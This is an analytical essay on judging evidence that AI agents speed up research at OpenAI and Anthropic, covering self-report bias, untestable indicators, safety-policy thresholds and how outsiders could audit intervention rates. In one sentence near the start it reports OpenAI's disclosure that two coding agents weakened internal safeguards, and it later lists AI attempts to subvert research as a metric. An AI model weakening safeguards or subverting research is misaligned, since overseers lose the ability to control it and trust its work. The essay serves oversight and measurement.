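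A company's admission of slow progress is weaker evidence if the company benefits from looking slow. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. That would be an admission if the company were only trying to impress investors, but the statement also kept Anthropic below the threshold in its own safety policy. The company later said in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. Faster research appeals to investors, and a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so neither statement is clearly against Anthropic's interest.

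OpenAI's disclosure that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards is a better example, since the disclosure had no obvious benefit for the company. But a company may admit something because it expects the news to come out anyway.

When a developer has a conflict of interest, the best adjustment is to assume that its self-reported results are not inflated on average, but to keep their large variance. In the worked example, this would raise the combined estimate from 1.9 to 2.0.

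### One post, many articles

Published repeats of OpenAI's figure of 3.1 count as one observation, because any mistake in OpenAI's count would be in every copy. The figure appears in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), in eWeek and in Friar's essay on OpenAI's business, and Fortune (2026) covered the research post it came from. If ten articles repeated the self-report in the worked example and a reader treated each as separate evidence, the self-report's share of the weight would rise from 13% to 62%.

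Copied figures can be hard to recognise when they have been recalculated. eWeek's 24.8 agent-hours, for example, is just 3.1 multiplied by eight. An article adds evidence only if it contains something its writer learned from another source, such as how OpenAI counts subagents.

Medical researchers have the same problem. Three of the 11 studies that Turner and colleagues started with shared the same comparison group of untreated women. The second and third studies added more treated women but no new untreated ones, so the team kept only the first.

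Separate surveys can also share a source of error. In the worked example, if a company ran three polls and the same optimism affected all of them, the polls together should get 14% of the weight. Treating their biases as unrelated would give them 31%.

### Where estimates of bias could come from

*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes three ways to choose values like the inflation of 1.5 and standard deviation of 0.4 in the worked example: expert judgement, outside data and statistical modelling. Outside data are preferable when they exist. One group of researchers corrected the results of observational studies after other research had found that the median study of this kind overstated a treatment's effect by 30%. For AI agents, such data could come from three sources.

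Benchmark scores are the most obvious source for estimating the bias in self-reported results, because developers and outsiders sometimes test the same model. The average difference between their scores would estimate the expected bias, and the spread of the differences would estimate its variance. But Reuel and colleagues published only the size of the disagreements, not their direction, so the average can't be calculated from their results. Even estimates from complete data would apply poorly to agent-workdays. A benchmark score can't exceed 100% and comes from a fixed set of tasks, whereas a ratio of agent hours to human hours has no ceiling and depends on counting rules the developer chooses.

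METR's 2025 trial is more useful for staff surveys. Its programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. That is an inflation of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80), the value used in the worked example. The trial's confidence interval puts the average inflation between 1.3 and 1.7.

This correction reduces the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll to 2.7. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.4, the plausible range is 1.2 to 5.8, which includes both Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 and the staff's answer. The 0.4 is a guess, because one trial can't show how much the bias varies between workplaces. The correction also assumes that people overstate large and small gains by the same factor. Anthropic's staff have more practice with agents than METR's programmers had, which might make them better judges, but they also have more reason to believe in the product.

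*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) suggests ways to combine measured bias with this sort of judgement. In one, experts see data on the bias in similar trials before they judge a particular trial. An expert on AI agents could start from 1.5 and then explain why Anthropic's value should be higher or lower.

None of this helps with OpenAI's 3.1, since its agents' running time comes from logs and not from anyone's impression.

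Drug trials provide far more data on how a company's interest affects published results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were also less likely to match their results. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received the treatment.

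Newer research shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Only five of these 409 trials had data available to others. Bias is one possible explanation, but companies may also pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work, and successful trials may attract more citations.

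Dividing a developer's figure by 1.27 would be a mistake, because that number measures how much more often sponsored studies reported favourable results, not how large the claimed effects were. Cochrane could not combine the data on effect sizes. The direction of the bias may also differ, since a drug company nearly always wants its product to look effective, while an AI developer sometimes benefits from looking slow. The finding that standard quality checks can miss a sponsor's bias does apply to AI developers.

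### Weights or strict ranking

A simpler rule, strict ranking, is to use a lower tier only where no evidence from a higher tier is available. In the worked example, this means using the outsider's 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 2.6, and ignoring the self-report. The weighted estimate and its range are the same to one decimal place.

Strict ranking and weighting give different results when the better evidence is imprecise. If the outsider's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.16, strict ranking would give a range of 0.7 to 5.1. Weighting would narrow it to about 1 to 3.7, because it uses the information in the self-report that strict ranking discards.

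Turner and colleagues reassessed the evidence for an injection that helps prevent women with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. An official British appraisal had found 11 relevant studies but drew its main conclusions from the two that best matched the treatment and patients in question. When the team adjusted eight of the studies for bias, those two changed the most. The injection still appeared effective, but the variance of the combined result nearly tripled. The team argues that discarding the other studies and treating the chosen ones as perfect is a stronger judgement than estimating the bias of each.

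Critics of weighting can reply that the estimates of bias are often invented. In the example with the imprecise outsider, the narrower range depends on the self-report's bias having a standard deviation of 0.4. If the true figure is 0.8, the range should be 0.8 to 4.4, which is not much narrower than the range from strict ranking. Weighting helps most when the other evidence is weak, which is also when a wrong guess about bias does the most damage. Villner and Bottai warn that experts' mistakes directly affect the adjusted result. Strict ranking requires no such guesses, and two readers who agree on the tiers will reach the same answer.

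But readers still have to combine strict ranking with directness, or METR's 2025 trial would overrule Anthropic's poll.

Villner and Bottai describe a compromise that gives each type of study a fixed weight, such as 1 for randomised trials, 0.5 for registry data and 0.2 for reports on series of patients. This is easy to apply, but it doesn't correct for the direction of a bias, so an inflated figure with a weight of 0.2 counts for less but is still inflated.

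Strict ranking is better when a high tier has a direct and reasonably precise figure, because weighting would hardly change the answer. Otherwise, weighting is worth the effort if the analyst publishes the assumed biases and shows how the result changes with them. In Turner and colleagues' study, four assessors judged the biases separately, and their combined results were similar enough to support the same conclusion.

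There is no outside estimate to combine with OpenAI's 3.1, so the range depends entirely on the assumed bias. If inflation and understatement are equally likely, a standard deviation of 0.2 for the bias gives a range of 2.1 to 4.6, and one of 0.4 gives 1.4 to 6.8. No measurement supports either standard deviation. Listing the counting rules that could change this figure is more honest than printing an interval.

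## When an indicator should be treated as untestable

Some figures deserve no weight for a particular claim because they would probably have been the same if the claim were false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that agents have doubled the speed of OpenAI's research, and then learns that the agents run for 3.1 workdays per human workday. If a ratio that high was equally likely with or without the doubling, the estimate should stay at 30%. If it was 80% likely with the doubling and 70% without it, the estimate should rise to 33%, a change that hardly matters when every input is a guess.

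An indicator is untestable for a claim if no available observation could show the claim to be false. Any one of these conditions is usually enough:

- The developer hasn't defined the indicator, or has changed the definition along the way.
- Outsiders can't see the numbers that go into it.
- Nobody named in advance a value that would count against the claim.
- The measuring instrument has reached its ceiling.
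- Nobody can still make a comparison with work done without AI.

Whether an indicator should be treated as untestable depends on the claim it is used to support. Showing how long agents ran doesn't require a comparison with work done without AI, but showing that they made people more productive does. METR's repeat trial of that second claim failed because too many programmers refused to work without AI. Similarly, METR's time-horizon tasks can still rank weak models, but they can't measure how far the newest models' time horizons exceed 16 hours.

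Nobody said in advance what volume of code would change their estimate of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. In the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the daily volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the two figures are comparable, code per person grew more than fivefold in one quarter, yet nobody seems to think that Anthropic's research became five times as fast. If code volume can grow that much without much changing anyone's estimate of research speed, it is not a useful test of those estimates.

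### In principle, for now, or only in private

A claim is untestable in principle if its supporters could explain away any result. Toner and colleagues found something close to this at their workshop. Some participants expected AI research to automate itself quickly and others expected progress to level off, and each group held assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary. In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 quotes a workshop example about models' trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic sees this as a bottleneck, while an optimist sees a fault in the surrounding software and expects models to catch up once someone fixes it.

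The essay connects this to a long-running debate in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could prove it wrong. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction also depends on background assumptions. A believer can give up one of those assumptions instead of the hypothesis, and is sometimes right to do so. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He tried the same explanation when Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, but that planet didn't exist, and physicists needed Einstein's theory of gravity to explain the orbit.

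Explaining away one bad result is therefore not a mistake in itself. Le Verrier's explanations were respectable because other astronomers could look for the planets he predicted. Someone who blames poor software for an agent's failures can make that claim testable by naming a date by which better software should have fixed them. elsiejang1 fears that decisive evidence will arrive too late to help policymakers. That may be too pessimistic, since METR's study at Anthropic changed the minds of people who had expected no acceleration, although it did not settle how far the acceleration will go.

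Other claims are untestable only for now, because the longer tasks or newer models needed to test them don't exist yet.

A claim may also have been properly tested, but in a way the public can't inspect because the developer holds the records or has redacted an outsider's report. The weight the result deserves then depends on its source. A developer's unsupported figure deserves little weight, but more than none.

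### OpenAI's ratio and intervention rate

The 3.1 figure can support the claim that agent use at OpenAI rose. A ratio that stayed below 1 in August would have counted against that claim. Outsiders can't see the logs, so only OpenAI has tested the claim, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

The same figure can't support the claim that research tripled, even if the logs were released, because no value of the ratio would contradict that claim. If faster agents halved the ratio, nobody would conclude that research had slowed down. If it rose to 8, OpenAI's own warning that progress probably won't keep pace with its metrics would still apply. Testing the claim requires a measure of research results and some idea of what they would have been without the agents.

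Another problem with the intervention rate is that OpenAI hasn't defined what counts as an intervention. The rate can still support the modest claim that people step in on a good share of the longer tasks, because the lowest true rate in the earlier table of classifier errors was 38%.

OpenAI's intervention rate can't show whether agents need less supervision. It can also fall because people are paying less attention or rise because the work is harder, so someone with a firm opinion could fit it to any figure OpenAI publishes next. Counting defects found later would help to separate these explanations. If interventions fell on similar tasks, a steady or lower defect count would suggest that the agents had improved, while a higher count would suggest that people were missing mistakes.

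### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals. By September 2026 the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" that would use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and by March 2028 it wanted a "true automated AI researcher". He added that the company might fail completely (announcement reproduced by elsiejang1). In its September 2026 post, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

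Altman set a date, which makes the goal better than a vague promise, but he did not set a pass mark. The September post defined the intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. An agent would fit this definition whether it completed one three-day task out of twenty or nineteen. The post's text gives no success rate for tasks of that length, and its intervention figure stops at eight hours.

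The description also seems to have softened. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) described the goal in March as an "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days. An agent can be autonomous under human direction if a person assigns the task and then leaves the agent alone. But a reader of the March description could reasonably have expected a system that needed little help, and people stepped in on over half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour group. The September definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs, though Altman may have meant them only as a hardware plan.

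Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company graded its own work at every stage, from choosing the goal to announcing the result. It suggests instead watching how quickly OpenAI releases better models. Release dates are public, but they are a poor test of what agents contribute, because more computing power can bring a release forward and a safety problem can delay it. OpenAI paused some training during the summer for security reasons unrelated to whether its agents could do an intern's work.

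This leaves the claim that OpenAI's agents carry out some well-defined research tasks with human help. The claim that they can do a junior researcher's job is untestable until OpenAI publishes results for the longer tasks. The company could avoid the same problem in 2028 by publishing a pass mark now. For example, it could state what share of randomly chosen projects lasting several days an agent must complete without intervention, and have outsiders judge the results.

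### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety policy, sets a much more precise threshold for automated research. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It will also consider the threshold met if it sees AI capabilities improve, or expects them to improve, at twice the usual rate and automated research is a plausible cause. The usual rate means both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

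Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a usual year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, a doubled year must bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition in April after readers asked for more clarity, and said the substance had not changed significantly.

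The word "expects" became important in November. On 2 November, Infobae reports, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold "imminently". On 10 November it told them that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. Anthropic explained that the decision rested on its overall pace and on its expectations for later models, and not on observations of the models it already had. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole company.

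Acting on an expectation makes sense when the purpose is to trigger precautions. Benchmark scores arrive after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

An expectation is much weaker evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. The declaration can therefore support the claim that Anthropic expects progress to double, but not that progress has already doubled. METR's measurement doesn't settle whether it has, because the interval reported by The Indian Express, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values well below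 and well above 2.

Readers can supply the missing value. Anthropic has put its usual growth on its capabilities index at about 13.6 points a year, so doubled growth would be about 27 points. If its best model in November 2027, released or not, scores less than 20 points above its best model of November 2026, growth will have been closer to the usual rate than to the doubled one, which should count against the expectation. A test after three months would be less reliable because one large training run can add several points at once.

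The causal part of the threshold is harder to test. Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it is hard to imagine a result that would make this implausible. Even well-informed people have read the threshold differently. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that it apparently had. The later date explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

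### What an untestable indicator does to a forecast

Forecasting platforms have a procedure for questions that nobody can settle. Metaculus, where people earn points for accurate forecasts, annuls a question when the events are clear but the wording doesn't provide a way to judge them. It resolves a question as ambiguous when the wording is fine but nobody can establish what happened. Neither kind of question counts toward anyone's score.

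The forecasting question "Will OpenAI have an automated research intern by September 2026?" would probably be annulled unless its author had defined "intern" and chosen a judge. "Will OpenAI announce that it has one?" would easily resolve as yes, but people would then be forecasting an announcement rather than the capability itself.

An untestable indicator should not change a forecast, just as an annulled question does not change a score. The forecaster keeps the earlier estimate and doesn't narrow the range around it. If anything, the range should widen as the older evidence ages. Unlike an annulled question, which a platform closes for good, an indicator can be revisited when the missing observation becomes available, so it helps to write down what that observation is and when to look for it. The dates in this table are suggestions.

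| Claim | Status | Missing observation | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent use rose | Tested only in private | Running hours that an outsider has checked | 31 March 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tripled | Untestable in principle from the ratio | A measure of research results, with a comparison | 6 September 2027 |
| OpenAI's agents need less supervision | Untestable for now | A definition, relabelled sessions and a count of defects | 31 March 2027 |
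| OpenAI's agents can do an intern's job | Untestable for now | Success rates on tasks lasting several days | 6 September 2027 |
| Anthropic's progress is doubling | Untestable for now | Later models' scores on an unchanged index | 10 November 2027 |

Anthropic's row may need to be reviewed earlier, because Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands relative to the policy. ETV Bharat reproduced his statement on 6 November.

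Treating an indicator as untestable rules out using it to support a larger claim, but the data remain useful for narrower questions. The 3.1 figure, for example, can still help anyone who wants to know whether agent use rose, or how much computing power a research organisation might soon need. If a reader thinks an indicator carries a little information about a larger claim, it is best to state how likely the figure would have been if the claim were false. In the forecaster's case, doing so moved the estimate by three percentage points.

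The rule also applies to beliefs, not actions. A government might reasonably prepare for faster AI progress because Anthropic expects it, even though nobody outside the company can test that expectation yet. People can prepare for something that has a one-in-three chance of happening without believing that it will happen.

A more serious worry is that developers could exploit the rule by keeping the inputs to embarrassing numbers secret, so that those numbers are disregarded. But treating an indicator as untestable does not mean assuming that all is well. A developer that relies on such an indicator to argue that its model is safe still has to support the argument with other evidence. METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report took this approach when it agreed with the report's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

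Other people can also decide beforehand how to interpret a developer's silence. Someone writing a forecasting question can specify that it resolves as no if the developer publishes nothing by the deadline. A regulator could presume that a company has crossed a threshold until the company shows otherwise. If a developer publicly promised a figure by a certain date and doesn't deliver it, the silence is some evidence.

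### How to make the figures testable again

OpenAI could begin by publishing, before its next measurement, its rules for counting subagents, waiting time and staff hours, along with examples of messages that do and don't count as interventions. This would take almost no effort. When it has to change a rule, it could report a few months of results under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see how much of the difference in results comes from the rule change.

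For the agent-workday ratio, an auditor could compare the logs of agent sessions with billing records. OpenAI already values its researchers' usage at the prices it charges customers, so it must keep some record of the tokens they use. Tokens that match no logged session would point to agents missing from the count, which OpenAI admits is incomplete. A session with ten logged hours but only a few minutes of token use would point to an agent that spent most of its time waiting. The comparison would test the ratio of 3.1 as a measure of activity, but it would not show whether the work was any good.

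The intervention rate needs people to read sessions. Outsiders could draw a random sample, label each session without seeing the classifier's answer, and calculate the rate themselves. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of sessions with an intervention and n is the number of sessions. With p at 0.5 and n at 400, the margin is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points either way. That is easily small enough to tell a true rate of 38% from one of 55%, but barely small enough to confirm "over half", because a result of 55% would have a range of about 50% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take around 2,400 sessions.

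All 400 sessions have to come from the group in question. If only a tenth of OpenAI's sessions were successful tasks of four to eight hours, a sample of 400 from the whole organisation would contain about 40 of them, and the margin would be 15 points. The auditors also have to sample individual sessions rather than choose people and read several sessions from each, because one person's sessions resemble each other. If they read ten sessions from each of 40 researchers, and the correlation between sessions by the same person were 0.2, the 400 sessions would give only as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 8 points.

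The auditors should also review the sessions the classifier set aside as uncertain, since leaving those out may have raised the published rate. They should have two people label each session and report how often their labels differ, because a larger sample can't make a vague definition clearer.

All of this would take little staff time compared with recent audits. If a session takes half an hour to read, two readers for each of 400 sessions need 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. METR's study at Anthropic took more than twice as much staff time. Anthropic also plans to keep some of the necessary records for its own purposes. Its policy calls for central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. An outside auditor could sample the same logs.

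### Confidential reporting or public disclosure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They judge how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be. The table shows six of the metrics.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | High | Low |
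| How researchers divide their time, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

Companies already publish the kinds of metrics that are easiest to collect and least sensitive. Defect counts, which would do most to explain a falling intervention rate, are harder to collect and more sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest checking randomly selected pieces of work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and recording how closely a person had reviewed each one and when someone found the defect. They warn that companies may define a defect differently, and that a quick glance and a detailed audit can both be counted as "human review". They also recommend reading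 the metrics together, because more AI involvement in major decisions would be more concerning if defects were also rising.

They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. These metrics include AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, and how companies allocate their computing power. Officials could then test claims that outsiders can't, but the tests would be private.

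Cotra prefers public disclosure. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she doubts that industry totals would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess which number belonged to which company. She also argues that nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, so interpreting them requires open scientific discussion. In her view, a small agency with few technical staff might read the evidence too slowly, or fail to convince others when it raised the alarm. She compares this to a pandemic in which only governments could see infection data.

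She would like companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, instead of whenever they release a model. Companies then couldn't choose the timing, and the scores would reveal progress in unreleased models. She also wants to know the share of a company's code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is a better indicator than the share of code written by AI because it shows how often people have largely dropped out of the process, and because a forecaster can easily say in advance what value would count against a claim of near-full automation.

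Cotra's argument about open discussion is persuasive. Toby Ord could propose a different reading of the acceleration at Anthropic only because METR had published its estimates from the benchmark scores, and outsiders cannot do the same for the redacted evidence. Confidentiality makes more sense for details of attempted subversion, which could expose a company's weak points. But a competitor would learn very little from OpenAI's definition of an intervention. Developers could reasonably publish their definitions, totals and pass marks, and show individual sessions only to auditors.
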